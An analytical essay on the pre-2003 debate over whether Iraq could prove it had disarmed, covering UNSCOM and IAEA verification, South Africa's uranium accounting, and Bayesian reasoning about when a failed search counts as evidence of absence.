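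Butler had given the Council a similar account while in office. In the United Nations' *Report of the Executive Chairman on the activities of the Special Commission* (1998), he wrote that Iraq began to disclose its nuclear weapon work, biological weapons, VX and home-built missiles only after inspectors had found proof. Iraq maintained that it had stopped concealing things in late 1991, and that Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, had continued privately until he defected in August 1995. But in March 1998 inspectors found documents from 1993 that reflected a systematic state effort to conceal its missile programmes.

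In *Presentation of the Delegation of the Republic of Iraq*, the Iraqi officials Al-Sahaf, Al-Saadi and al-Qaysi (1998) told Council members that Iraq had held back some of its missiles for about two months in 1991 because it feared for its existence, and had then destroyed them on its own. They also admitted that Iraq had withheld information about its biological programme until 1995, but insisted that by then it had no such weapons left to conceal.

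Wolfowitz also took Iraq's response to the sanctions as a sign of its policy. He said that Iraq had given up an estimated $100 billion to $200 billion of oil revenue over twelve years in order not to comply. It is fair to ask why a government with nothing to hide would give up so much, but the inference holds only if Iraq believed that compliance would bring relief. A government that expects no reward has less reason to cooperate, whether or not it is hiding weapons. In August 1998, according to Iraq Television Network's *Aziz-Butler 3 August Talks* (1998), the deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, complained to Butler that the Council had not eased the sanctions by even one per cent, although in his view Iraq had long been in full compliance.

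Rumsfeld drew a different lesson, that inspectors in Iraq had discovered things only when defectors told them where to look. Powell gave an example from 1991, when the first searches of Iraq's main nuclear facilities found no sign of a weapons programme, and information from a defector then exposed it. Butler's account of the biological programme contradicts Rumsfeld's claim. Butler told Aziz that UNSCOM had concluded that Iraq had an offensive programme and had reported this to the Council in April 1995, four months before Kamel defected. Its inspectors reached that conclusion by accounting for the growth media used to culture bacteria, analysing equipment and interviewing staff, while Iraq denied having such a programme.

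So Iraq's denials were very weak evidence. But inspectors had sometimes detected false ones, although they took four years to uncover the biological programme. Iraq's dishonesty before 1998 also could not prove what it had done since.

### Butler's objection to a list

The argument over the burden of proof began before the Bush administration. In April 1998, when Iraq was claiming that it had no banned weapons left, Butler told the Council that its resolutions required Iraq to declare what it had, the commission to verify the declaration, and the weapons to be destroyed under supervision. His mandate did not allow him to accept "disarmament by declaration alone".

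Iraq wanted to know exactly what it still had to do. Butler was willing to name priorities but warned against treating them as a finite list, because Iraq might satisfy the list while withholding other material that the commission did not know about. Such a list would transfer "the onus of establishing the basic facts" from Iraq to the commission and become the standard of proof. The resolutions provided that Iraq "should submit its truth for verification by the Commission, not the reverse". At a press conference on 4 June, Butler also said that Iraq had to declare its biological weapons truthfully and that the commission did not have to prove they were gone (United Nations, 1998).

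Butler worried about completeness, because a list shows the inspected state how much the inspectors know and therefore what it can safely leave undisclosed.

The Iraqi delegation's objection was just as reasonable. If UNSCOM could always add to its list, Iraq could not hope for an end to inspections or sanctions. The delegation said that UNSCOM had first wanted an account of missile engines and launchers and, after getting one, had asked about warheads, then propellant, then production tools. It had named seven outstanding chemical issues in February 1997, and had added two more after five of them were settled. Al-Qaysi complained that Iraq had to defend itself "against the unknown", because UNSCOM claimed to hold contrary evidence but would not share it.

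The delegation also challenged UNSCOM by quoting its June 1995 report, issued under Butler's predecessor. The commission had said then that a verified accounting of every element of the old programmes was "beyond the realm of possibility", because of the wars Iraq had fought and the material and records it had destroyed. It was still confident that Iraq no longer had any significant missile or chemical capability. Kamel defected two months later, which the delegation conceded had damaged Iraq's credibility, so Butler had some reason to be stricter.

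In practice Butler compromised by giving the Council an informal paper in June 1998 that listed specific tasks Iraq had to complete before he could report that it had disarmed. IPS's *UN Offers 'Road Map' for Future Disarmament* (1998) quoted him as saying that, if Iraq told the truth, his October report could be different from any before it. According to the United Nations (1998), Iraq rejected the list and refused to discuss some items, including VX and missile propellant. The next year, in Resolution 1284, the Council itself called for precise tasks, which was closer to what Iraq had wanted.

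Aziz also complained of the same treatment on the nuclear file, which was the IAEA's responsibility. He told Butler that the United States and Britain had used a few trivial questions in the agency's latest report to stop the Council from moving the file from disarmament to monitoring, although most members wanted the move.

Butler also distinguished between two kinds of verification. He wrote that inspectors must "verify positively" that banned weapons were gone where they had existed, and "verify negatively" that a state with factories able to make such weapons was not making them. He depended on Iraq's records for positive verification but expected to do negative verification through monitoring in the field. By 2003 the main nuclear question was whether Iraq had started again, which called for negative verification. Under Butler's scheme, inspectors would have answered much of that question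 through field monitoring.

### "It is for the accusers to prove otherwise"

Iraq's ambassador to the United Nations, Mohammed Aldouri, replied to the American argument on 7 March 2003, at the meeting where ElBaradei gave his main finding. In a speech quoted by the Iraq Inquiry, the official British inquiry into the war, Aldouri said that Iraq had made the strategic decision to disarm in 1991 and had either declared its banned weapons or destroyed them on its own. He said that the declarations the Council kept asking for all concerned the details of that destruction. "It is for the accusers to prove otherwise, if they possess any evidence," he said.

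This was a weak answer about chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had admitted making them, and Resolution 687 required it to destroy them under international supervision. Because Iraq destroyed them in secret, only Iraq could explain what had happened to them, and it could not reasonably ask others to prove that it had not destroyed them.

Aldouri had a better case on the nuclear programme, partly because of what American officials had claimed. Rumsfeld said that the United States knew Iraq had weapons of mass destruction and active chemical, biological and nuclear programmes, which went further than saying that Iraq had failed to prove its innocence. Powell told the Council that every statement he made was backed by solid sources. Since American officials claimed to know these things, it was fair to ask how they knew, whoever had the burden of proof.

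American officials moved between claiming to know about Iraq's weapons programmes and putting the burden of proof on Iraq. At the New York meeting Michael Gordon, a *New York Times* reporter, told Wolfowitz that the IAEA's evidence so far suggested the aluminium tubes were for rockets, and that no government had given the agency enough information to check the uranium story. Wolfowitz replied that there was a lot of evidence, but soon fell back on the burden of proof, pointing to Iraq's failure to change its attitude.

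Powell told the Council that there was "no indication that Saddam Hussein has ever abandoned" his nuclear weapons programme. A month later ElBaradei reported no evidence or plausible indication that Iraq had revived it. Both statements could be true, because inspectors could find no sign of a restart and still have no proof that the government had given up the idea for good. Whether someone finds Powell's statement decisive or prefers ElBaradei's therefore depends on whether they put the burden of proof on Iraq or on its accusers.

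### Did the nuclear books show a gap?

Wolfowitz's comparison with an auditor applies only if there are records and a discrepancy in them that needs explaining. For chemical and biological weapons, there were both. The White House cited UNSCOM's findings that Iraq had not accounted for 2,160 kilograms of growth media, 1.5 tons of VX, 550 artillery shells filled with mustard gas and 400 bombs that could carry biological agents. It estimated that the growth media alone could have produced 26,000 litres of anthrax, three times what Iraq had declared.

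Such a gap does not prove that the goods still exist. Iraq told the Council in 1998 that the discrepancy in the mustard shells appeared after it found old documents and gave them to UNSCOM in December 1995. The documents showed more shells before the Gulf War than Iraq had previously declared, and Iraq blamed the difference of 500 to 600 shells on wartime bombing. If that account is right, the discrepancy arose because Iraq disclosed more information.

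Much less was unresolved about Iraq's nuclear programme, as the IAEA had accounted for all the significant material. In April 1998, according to the Iraq Inquiry, ElBaradei reported that Iraq had satisfactorily consolidated its declaration, and that its summary of what the programme had achieved was consistent with the agency's own picture. He could not verify three Iraqi claims: that Kamel had acted on nuclear matters without the government's knowledge, that Iraq had followed up no foreign offers of help beyond the centrifuge assistance it had declared, and that a high governmental committee, which Iraq had earlier described as set up in June 1991 under Aziz, had never been an established body. These gaps were more about the programme's history than about missing material. The closest thing to missing material was 32 tonnes of HMX explosive, whose use Iraq had explained but the agency could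 not measure.

The main charge in 2003, however, was that Iraq had started a new programme, which would not show up as a discrepancy in the records of the old one. Inspectors therefore had no gap in those records that they could ask Iraq to explain as evidence of a new programme. They could only check where the allegations came from and look for the programme itself. The IAEA followed up the allegations about the tubes, the magnets and the uranium deal.

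An auditor who gets no explanation for a gap refuses to approve the accounts and perhaps calls the police, but a prosecutor still has to prove the theft before anyone goes to prison. By the same reasoning, an unexplained gap in Iraq's accounts was a good reason to keep sanctions and inspections in place. Wolfowitz, however, used the comparison to support disarming Iraq by force if necessary.

He could have replied that the stakes were far higher than in any embezzlement case, and he did quote President Bush's warning that to assume the regime's good faith was to bet the lives of millions. The harm a mistake could do may be a reason to act on weaker evidence than a court would want, but it does not make a mistake any less likely.

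### What would have counted as proof?

Wolfowitz said that if Iraq chose to comply, "we would know it". The first sign he listed was a full declaration of everything the United States knew Iraq had, along with programmes that American intelligence had probably not yet discovered. If Iraq had no nuclear programme, it could not have met this condition, because it had nothing to reveal. Nor could it have earned Rumsfeld's clean bill of health, which required it to point to its weapons. Wolfowitz also quoted Powell's complaint that, "most brazenly of all", Iraq had denied in its declaration that it had any prohibited programmes, but an honest government with no such programmes would have had to say the same.

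A reporter asked Rumsfeld whether the United States would accept only an admission. He said no, and added that it was not for him to say what it would accept. He said Iraq might declare, for example, that it had once had weapons but that all of them had been destroyed. But he had already said that the United States knew otherwise, so it is hard to see how he could have believed such a declaration.

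Wolfowitz's other signs were kinds of behaviour that even a government with nothing to reveal could have shown. It could have encouraged people to cooperate, stopped spying on the inspectors and, above all, let its scientists speak freely.

Wolfowitz's answer to Gordon makes the standard look harder to meet. He conceded that the United States might have been misinformed on some things, but said that in a country with a history of building "Potemkin villages" there was "absolutely no way to know" whether inspectors had seen the real tubes or a facade built to support a story. Taken literally, this would discount almost any evidence in Iraq's favour, because Iraq could have staged a rocket factory and forged the paperwork. Wolfowitz also believed that Iraq was coaching its scientists and sending intelligence officers to interviews in their place.

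He gave the best reply to this himself in the same answer, saying that if inspectors could go into places, talk freely to people and look at all the records, "you might be convinced". The proposal is serious because a facade is much harder to keep up across many independent sources. A government can fill one workshop with rocket parts, but it would struggle to get dozens of engineers, questioned separately and out of its reach, to agree on who ordered the tubes and when and why the specification changed. Their answers would also have to match years of minutes and the files of suppliers abroad. Butler had asked for records of this kind in 1998. He wanted the April 1991 directive on what to declare and what to keep, the later one on what to destroy, and the investigation into Kamel's defection. He told Aziz that these documents existed, but Aziz insisted that Iraq had nothing more to give.

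Iraq had not offered anything like this by the time Wolfowitz spoke. Even by 7 March, only two of the scientists the IAEA had selected had agreed to a private, unrecorded interview. On that point the United States had made a meaningful demand that Iraq could have met, and it was fair to complain that Iraq had not.

Yet some of the evidence about the tubes did not come from Iraq. Even if Iraq had set up a fake rocket factory, centrifuge specialists would still have known that the tubes would have needed to be redesigned for use in centrifuges.

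Free interviews would also have been hard to judge, because a scientist who truthfully says that there is no programme gives the same answer as one who is lying out of fear. Interviewing scientists abroad, with their families safe, would have made their answers more credible, but the Americans would still have had to be willing to believe a denial. Nobody outside the Iraqi government could have been certain that the records were complete. Wolfowitz did not say how many interviews, or which records, would have been enough. Doing so would have given Iraq the kind of finite list that Butler had warned against.

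## Could Iraq have proved that it had no programme?

South Africa, which the White House offered as its model, is a better guide to what a state can prove than Wolfowitz's list of signs, since the IAEA tested South Africa's declaration and accepted it. South Africa succeeded largely because it still had its uranium and the records of the plants that had enriched it. In early 2003 Iraq could have proved some things at once and others within months. But it had destroyed part of the evidence twelve years earlier, and American officials wanted to know some things that no state can prove.

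### How the IAEA checked South Africa's declaration

By 1989 South Africa had built six nuclear devices and part of a seventh. President F. W. de Klerk ordered them dismantled in February 1990. Armscor, the state arms company, melted down the highly enriched uranium and returned it to the Atomic Energy Corporation (AEC), which had produced it. The last of it arrived in September 1991, ten days before South Africa's safeguards agreement took effect. On 30 October South Africa declared its nuclear material and facilities to the IAEA, whose member states had asked it to verify that the declaration was complete.

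Inspectors could weigh the uranium that South Africa had declared. To find out whether it had made more, they had to reconstruct what its enrichment plants had done since the 1970s. According to the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992), the AEC first offered the operating records of the pilot plant, which had produced the weapon material. The inspection team thought these insufficient and also obtained the accounts of the pilot plant and of a larger, semi-commercial one, the history of all the uranium that had passed through them, and the pilot plant's electricity consumption since 1980. Safeguards agreements require states to keep records for only five years, but many of South Africa's went back to the mid-1970s. The team checked them at random for consistency and looked closely at periods when production had fluctuated.

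### The material balance

An enrichment plant neither creates nor destroys uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction in a uranium bomb. It takes in natural uranium, of which about 0.7 per cent is uranium-235, and separates it into an enriched product and a much larger quantity of depleted uranium. All the uranium-235 that went in must have come out in one of these two forms or still be inside the plant. Inspectors work out what is missing with a simple equation:

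Material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions) − (removals + closing stock)

With honest accounts, perfect measurements and no losses, the answer would be zero. Real measurements have errors, so it hardly ever is.

A hypothetical enrichment plant starts and finishes empty. Over its lifetime it receives 100 tonnes of natural uranium, containing 700 kilograms of uranium-235. The operator records 200 kilograms of uranium-235 in the enriched product and 489 kilograms in the depleted uranium. That leaves 700 − (200 + 489) = 11 kilograms unaccounted for.

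Suppose the measurements have a typical error (standard deviation) of 1.4 kilograms for the natural uranium, 1 kilogram for the product and 9.8 kilograms for the depleted uranium, which the operator measured carelessly because it was worth little. If the errors are independent, the combined error is √(1.4² + 1² + 9.8²), or about 10 kilograms. Measurement error alone would produce a gap of 11 kilograms or more, in one direction or the other, over a quarter of the time, so the gap is no reason to suspect the operator. But the accounts are also consistent with the loss of enough uranium-235 for a bomb, because a true loss of 31 kilograms would be only two standard deviations from the measured gap, and the IAEA's rule of thumb for one bomb is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form.

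Now suppose inspectors measure the depleted uranium again and find 498 kilograms, with an error of 2.5 kilograms. The gap falls to 2 kilograms and the combined error to about 3. A loss of 25 kilograms would now be more than seven standard deviations from the measured gap. The state only had to keep its depleted uranium and let inspectors measure it properly.

### The discrepancy in the South African accounts

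In 1992 the team calculated uranium-235 balances for both South African plants and found an apparent discrepancy in each. The AEC had measured its enriched product to the standards of the time, but it had no formal quality control programme for its measurements of depleted uranium, a major item in the balance. Its managers had thought the material had little financial value. They were also unwilling to interrupt production for a proper stocktaking, and they lacked instruments to measure the uranium held up inside the equipment.

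A massive reaction between the uranium gas and the hydrogen that carried it shut the pilot plant down in August 1979, according to Stumpf (1995), who headed the AEC. The plant restarted in April 1980 but did not deliver highly enriched uranium again until July 1981.

Team members made four more visits over the following year and re-examined particular periods of operation and shutdown. According to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), explanations from AEC staff and the historical records substantially reduced the pilot plant's discrepancy. Neither report gives the size of the discrepancy before or after this reduction.

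The team also used thousands of operating records to estimate how much highly enriched uranium the pilot plant could have produced. The AEC supplied technical reports on the chemical losses, peculiar to its process, that had affected output. The estimate was a valuable second check because it did not depend on the poor measurements of depleted uranium. To hide a bomb's worth of material, South Africa would have had to falsify its uranium accounts and make years of logs on equipment, feed and electricity agree with them.

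Finally, the team audited the transfers between the AEC and Armscor and concluded that all the highly enriched uranium supplied for weapons had come back and was under safeguards. The semi-commercial plant's discrepancy was still unresolved in September 1993. The team had given it lower priority because the plant was designed to make only low enriched uranium, which is unsuitable for a bomb.

The strength of the agency's wording depended on the quality of this evidence. In 1992 it reported that the team had "found no evidence" that the inventory was incomplete. In 1993 it called it "reasonable to conclude" that the pilot plant's output matched its intake, and that the declared amount of highly enriched uranium matched what the plant could have produced. The agency could draw this positive conclusion about a quantity because it had both a material balance and a capacity estimate. Neither the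 AEC nor Armscor had kept records of the natural and depleted uranium used in experimental devices, so the agency said only that it had no indication that "substantial amounts" of it were missing.

### What South Africa had kept back

South Africa was a less perfect model than the White House suggested. According to the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, the 1991 declaration did not mention the weapons programme, and de Klerk disclosed it only in March 1993. Stumpf argued that South Africa had no duty to reveal it earlier. He said that the treaty's obligations begin when a state joins, and that the agency's instruction to check completeness covered material and facilities but not programmes that had already ended.

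In 1992, acting on information they had received, the inspectors visited Vastrap, a military range in the Kalahari desert where South Africa had sunk two shafts in the 1970s to test nuclear devices. They saw a corrugated metal building, which South African officials described as an air force store and workshop. This was presumably the corrugated iron shed that, according to Stumpf, South Africa had put over one of the shafts in 1987. The inspectors took samples and correctly reported no evidence that anyone had tested nuclear devices there, but they did not report the shafts.

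South Africa also destroyed most of its secret weapon documents in the week before de Klerk's announcement. It withheld the shipping papers for its previously unsafeguarded uranium because it refused to identify the foreign suppliers. It had dismantled its weapons without international inspectors present, though an independent auditor appointed by de Klerk monitored the work.

South Africa had behaved rather like Iraq in these respects. It could still satisfy the agency about its bomb material because the uranium was there to weigh and the dismantling records were detailed enough to match against the AEC's accounts. In *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, Kelley (2023) draws lessons from his experience as an inspector in both countries. The first is that nobody should destroy evidence before inspectors can analyse it thoroughly.

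### Why chemical and biological weapons are harder to account for

A state can grow a large stock of bacteria from a small culture and make nerve agent from chemicals that civilian industry also uses. The uranium-235 in an enrichment plant's feed limits what the plant can produce, but no similar fixed quantity limits how much biological or chemical agent a state might have made. Inspectors have to estimate production from equipment, raw materials and the operator's account, and each estimate may be off by far more than a weighing error.

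Iraq's anthrax is an example. Blix told the Council in December 2002, as quoted in the Carnegie Endowment's *WMD in Iraq*, that Iraq had declared 8,500 litres but UNSCOM had calculated that it could have produced about 24,000. Iraq said that it had destroyed everything, but the evidence confirmed only that it had destroyed some. Iraq had none left if its account was true, but about 15,500 litres if it had made 24,000 and destroyed only 8,500. Inspectors could not narrow this range by measuring the anthrax again, because whatever Iraq had destroyed was gone.

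In early 2003, Iraq offered to help use advanced technology to measure how much anthrax it had destroyed. In the United Nations (2003) summary of the 7 March meeting, Blix warned that the results would be open to interpretation even if the method worked. The inspectors would still have to establish how much Iraq had produced.

Nuclear work is also harder to hide. Blix's inspectors had to consider claims that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile units, but a plant that can enrich enough uranium for a bomb will not fit on a lorry. Nuclear work leaves traces, and Kelley writes that the IAEA's river samples were useful evidence that Iraq was not secretly making plutonium.

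Traces can mislead, however. Laboratory contamination at the IAEA once produced false results that led to wrong accusations against Iraq. Early inspectors also took many soil samples around explosive test sites, but the samples were useless because soil naturally contains uranium. In South Africa, inspectors unexpectedly found highly enriched uranium at a firing site and traced it to a workshop where staff had handled both natural and highly enriched uranium. They could explain the result because South Africa gave them access to the workshop and the people who knew its history.

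### What Iraq had destroyed

In the summer of 1991 Iraq destroyed weapons, equipment and documents without inspectors present and without keeping adequate records. Baute called this its "most damaging concealment action". The IAEA later had to dig up the remains in the desert and inventory them to find out what had been in the nuclear programme. Even then, according to the Carnegie Endowment, inspectors could not verify some of the equipment and components Iraq claimed to have destroyed.

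The inspectors recovered part of the paper record. Baute writes that they had learned how Iraqi officials documented their work, so they could tell which original reports were missing, and after August 1995 they persuaded Iraq to hand them over.

Inspectors themselves caused some of the remaining gaps. Kelley recalls that they feared the Council might end the inspections early, so they hurried to destroy what they found. They wrecked centrifuge rotors before anyone had traced how the Iraqi designs had developed, and blew up buildings without learning how successful the experiments inside had been. When inspectors later asked about such items, Iraqi officials often refused to answer, saying that the inspectors ought to know what they had destroyed.

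Even perfect records from 1991, though, could not have shown that Iraq had built no new plant since 1998. South Africa's plants had left fifteen years of records, but if Iraq had built no new plant, there would be no logs or electricity bills to hand over. Iraq could offer only indirect evidence, such as the decay of its factories, and none of it would give a balance like the pilot plant's.

### "Unaccounted for" does not mean "existing"

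Nuclear accountants expect some material to be unaccounted for. The AEC calculated the amount for each year its plants operated, but the IAEA considered the measurements too uncertain to use. In the argument over Iraq, officials often took "unaccounted for" to mean hidden weapons.

Blix warned the Security Council that "one must not jump to the conclusion" that unaccounted-for weapons existed, though he said the possibility remained open. A discrepancy may mean that a state has hidden something, but it may equally mean that the state destroyed something without recording it, that someone overestimated production, or that the original records were wrong. To tell which explanation is right, inspectors need further evidence, such as residues at a destruction site or testimony from people who worked there.

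President Bush ignored the distinction between what Iraq could have made and what it possessed. He said that inspectors had concluded that Iraq had probably produced two to four times as much anthrax and other agents as it had admitted. As the Carnegie Endowment pointed out, the inspectors had said only that Iraq might have imported enough growth media to produce that much. Bush then described this quantity as a "massive stockpile" that Iraq had never accounted for.

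On 7 March, Iraq's ambassador made the opposite mistake when he told the Council that the inspectors had proved Iraq had no such weapons. Blix had reported only that they had found no evidence of prohibited activities so far, and he still had a list of unresolved issues.

### What investigators found after the war

After the invasion, the United States, Britain and Australia sent the Iraq Survey Group, a team of more than a thousand people, to look for the weapons. Kelley reports that the group confirmed almost all of the IAEA team's findings, and that Iraq had no nuclear programme of any kind in 2002 and 2003. In a 2006 retrospective, the CIA examined how Iraq's conduct had come to look like deception.

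Some writers have suggested that Saddam Hussein was deliberately ambiguous about his weapons in the hope of deterring an attack. Kelley rejects this because Iraqi officials told the inspectors plainly that all nuclear work had stopped after 1991 and offered to help them confirm it. His objection carries weight because he took part in the inspections, though he is also defending his own team's work. Saddam may still have wanted his neighbours to believe something different from what his officials told the inspectors.

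The outcome also does not show who had reasoned well before the war. Observers had similar reasons to distrust Iraq's denials in 1991 and 2003, and their suspicion was reasonable both times, although it was right in 1991 and wrong about the nuclear programme in 2003. Even if the Iraq Survey Group had found a centrifuge workshop, it would still have been wrong to treat every unexplained discrepancy as a weapon.

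It is fairer to criticise mistakes that people could have recognised at the time. One was treating "unaccounted for" as "existing", which Blix had warned against. Another was obscuring dissent from the American intelligence estimate of October 2002, which judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. Intelligence offices in the State Department and the Department of Energy disputed its nuclear findings. The version published before the war mentioned only that some "specialists" disagreed about the aluminium tubes, so readers could not tell that entire agencies had dissented.

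### How much Iraq could have proved

Iraq could have proved its willingness to cooperate almost immediately. It could have opened its sites, sent its scientists to private interviews from the start, searched its own archives and named the people who carried out the 1991 destruction. According to the United Nations, Iraq handed over lists of those who had destroyed chemical, biological and missile items only in February 2003. UNMOVIC reported that it could not understand why Iraq had not taken such steps earlier, since they might by then have produced results.

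Kelley describes Iraq in this period as highly cooperative, which is true of access to sites but hard to reconcile with the scientists' long resistance to private interviews. Blix thought that if Iraq could still name the people involved in the destruction, it must still have records of the quantities. This was a reasonable suspicion, but officials might have compiled the names from memory.

With more time, Iraq could probably have shown that it had no programme large enough to produce material for a bomb. Blix thought that verifying disarmament would take months, even with full cooperation, and the IAEA expected to give credible assurance on the nuclear file after two or three more months. South Africa's experience makes that estimate plausible. Kelley says that inspectors there understood the main facts about the dismantled weapons and the uranium within six months. The agency took nearly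 two years from the first inspection to reach its "reasonable to conclude" finding on the pilot plant, and did not draw its formal conclusion about the whole country until 2010.

The cases are not directly comparable. Iraq had far less material to account for, but inspectors had more reason to look for a hidden plant there. Still, confirmation had taken years in the White House's own model case, although Wolfowitz had cited David Kay's view that confirming a voluntary disarmament should not take months or years.

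Iraq could no longer prove exactly how much it had destroyed in 1991, however well it cooperated. This was its own fault, because inspectors could have counted and weighed the items if Iraq had let them watch the destruction.

No state could prove that it had no small group secretly designing a bomb, that it would never change its mind, or that it had declared every small quantity of nuclear material. In 2014, two years after the IAEA had concluded that Iraq had no undeclared nuclear material, a few kilograms of undeclared uranium compounds were found in Mosul. Kelley believes that the agency's safeguards department had not known about them. Iraq's declaration had been incomplete, although so small a quantity does not amount to a weapons programme.

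## When is a failed search evidence of absence?

No state can prove that it has declared everything, so other governments have to decide how much a search that finds nothing should reassure them. The popular slogan "the absence of evidence is not the evidence of absence" suggests that it should not reassure them at all. Rumsfeld used those words at a press conference at NATO headquarters in Brussels on 6 June 2002. UN inspectors had left Iraq in December 1998 and did not return until November 2002, so there was no recent search that could have failed when he spoke, although *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, by the philosopher Stephens (2011), presents his remark as a comment on the inspectors' failure to find weapons.

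The date matters because the slogan holds for people who have not looked. Stephens points out that someone who never checks the snow around a cabin for bear tracks learns nothing about bears from not having seen tracks. By March 2003 the inspectors had looked, so the strength of their failure to find anything as evidence of absence depended on how good their search had been.

The slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is much older than arms inspection. Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, traces it to a dispute among Victorian geologists over boulders in England that did not match the local rock. Most geologists thought glaciers had carried them there. Henry Howorth proposed that Danish pirates had used some of them as anchors, and asked where the glacier had left its terminal moraine, the ridge of debris that marks the end of its advance.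 Thomas Sheppard replied in 1895 that geologists had already identified a possible moraine. He added that there could have been an ice sheet even without one, and cited the slogan as a remark by Dugald Bell.

Two years later Bell himself argued from absence. He denied that the sea had once covered the land, because it would have left traces in many places and geologists had found hardly any. The two positions are compatible, because finding almost no traces across a whole country is much stronger evidence than one missing moraine.

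### The calculation

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, expresses Bell's reasoning in numbers. Let p be an observer's probability, before the search, that a state has a secret programme. Let d be the detection probability, the chance that the search would have found a programme if there was one. Assume for now that inspectors never raise a false alarm.

They can then come back with nothing in two ways. Either there is a programme and they missed it, which has probability p(1 − d), or there is no programme, which has probability 1 − p. Together these come to 1 − pd. The probability that there is a programme, once they have found nothing, is the first divided by the total:

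P(programme, given nothing found) = p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

In a hypothetical group of 100 countries, 50 have a secret programme, so p = 0.5. If d = 0.7, inspectors find 35 of the programmes and miss 15. They also find nothing in the other 50 countries. So 65 countries receive clean reports, and 15 of them, or 23 per cent, have a programme.

Now suppose that 90 of the 100 countries have a programme. The same inspectors find 63 and miss 27, and they find nothing in the other 10 countries. Of the 37 countries with clean reports, 27, or 73 per cent, have a programme. A much better search, with d = 0.95, would lower that to 31 per cent.

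Two governments can therefore read the same report, agree on how good the search was, reason correctly and still disagree, because they held different beliefs before the inspection. The one that started at 50 per cent now thinks a programme unlikely, at 23 per cent, and the one that started at 90 per cent still thinks it likely, at 73 per cent.

Written as odds, a probability of 90 per cent is 9 to 1. Finding nothing multiplies both governments' odds by the same number, 1 − d. This multiplier is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under its rival. With d = 0.7, the sceptical government's odds fall from 9 to 2.7, and the neutral government's from 1 to 0.3. Intelligence agencies have long known about this kind of reasoning. According to the CIA's *Theorem for Prediction*, one of the agency's offices used Bayes' equation in 1967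 to simulate how analysts make predictions in a crisis.

The starting estimate also determines how good a search has to be. If a government thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a programme exists, a search that finds nothing will lower that estimate to 5 per cent only if it had about a 95 per cent chance of detecting a programme. A government that starts at 90 per cent needs a search with a 99.4 per cent chance of detection, which is probably beyond any inspectorate.

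False alarms weaken a clean report somewhat. If inspectors accuse an innocent state with probability f, the multiplier becomes (1 − d)/(1 − f). If they are as likely to accuse an innocent state as a guilty one, the multiplier is 1 and a clean report provides no evidence either way.

### Can finding nothing be a sign of hiding?

In January 2003 Rumsfeld went beyond the slogan by suggesting that the inspectors' failure to find anything could be evidence that Iraq was not cooperating. An invented example helps to separate what is right in this suggestion from what is wrong. An analyst assigns a probability of 0.3 to a programme so well hidden that no inspector could find it, 0.3 to a programme that inspectors are certain to find, and 0.4 to no programme.

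The inspectors find nothing, which rules out the findable programme. The remaining probabilities add up to 0.7, so the analyst divides each by 0.7 to make them add up to 1. The probability of a hidden programme rises from 0.3 to 0.43, and the probability of no programme rises from 0.4 to 0.57. The probability that the state has any programme falls from 0.6 to 0.43.

The analyst is rightly less worried about Iraq after the search, even though two of its implications sound alarming. A perfectly hidden programme is now more likely than it was before. And if Iraq has a programme, it must be perfectly hidden, whereas before the search there was only a 50% chance that any programme would be.

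Strevens (2008), in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, uses the term "risk principle" for the rule that if one result of a test would support a hypothesis, the opposite result has to count against it. If the inspectors had found a centrifuge hall, American officials would have cited it as proof of a programme. Not finding a hall therefore had to count as evidence against one, even if only slightly.

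Rumsfeld's inference works for someone who already knows that the weapons exist. A cooperative government would have shown them to the inspectors, so if the inspectors saw none, the government was not cooperating. Rumsfeld said that the United States did know. But with p = 1, the formula gives 1 for every d below 1, so no imperfect search could have changed his mind. An observer who is unsure whether the weapons exist also has to consider that there may have been nothing to show.

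Uncertainty is therefore Stephens's first condition for treating a failed search as evidence of absence. He also requires that the evidence sought be more likely if the thing exists than if it does not, and that the searcher consider everything else she knows. Suppose she is staying in the cabin with a friend who always covers up bear tracks. Clean snow is then equally likely with or without a bear, so it gives her no information.

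This is the best case for Wolfowitz's worry about Potemkin villages, since Iraq did conceal evidence in 1991. But the friend's habit makes clean snow worthless as evidence without making a bear more likely. If he covers up the tracks only half the time, and she would otherwise have noticed them on four visits out of five, d falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and clean snow is still some evidence that there is no bear. If she sees broom marks, she has a reason for suspicion, but then she has found something, as inspectors did when they photographed a convoy leaving an Iraqi camp in 1991.

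Taking account of everything known also helped Iraq, because "they found nothing" leaves out the decayed factories and the scattered centrifuge staff.

Stephens acknowledges that his argument shows whether a failed search should raise or lower belief, but not by how much, and that other evidence may outweigh the failed search. He also allows that Rumsfeld may have meant only that a failed search does not logically entail absence. That is true, but it would also be true of a search that had covered every building in Iraq except one.

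### What 148 clean sites can show

The number of inspections is a poor guide to the detection probability. *Missing data as data* credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand with the rule of three, a statistical shortcut for searches that find nothing. If an event does not occur in n randomly chosen cases, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its frequency in the whole population runs from zero to about 3/n.

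If a share r of all cases has the feature, the chance that n random cases all lack it is (1 − r)^n, which is close to e^(−rn) when r is small. This chance falls to 5 per cent when rn is about 3, which is where the 3 comes from. If the share were above 3/n, a search of n random cases would therefore find at least one with the feature more than 95 per cent of the time.

Drug researchers use the rule for side effects. If none of 300 patients suffers liver failure, the true rate could still be as high as 1 per cent. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples of more than 30, but tells reviewers to ask first how thoroughly and for how long the researchers looked for side effects. A trial that never tested patients' livers would also report no mild liver damage.

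By the time they withdrew, the IAEA's inspectors had visited some 148 locations in Iraq. If they had chosen these at random, and would have recognised nuclear work wherever they saw it, finding none would, by the rule of three, put an upper bound of 3/148, or about 2 per cent, on the share of all locations where such work was under way. That would be strong evidence against a programme spread over a large part of Iraqi industry, but very weak evidence against a single workshop. Suppose that Iraq had 10,000 places where a workshop could be hidden. The bound would allow for 200 of them, and a random sample of 148 places would have a 1.5 per cent chance of including the only one. An observer who initially put the probability of a hidden workshop at 50 per cent would lower it only to 49.6 per cent after the search found nothing.

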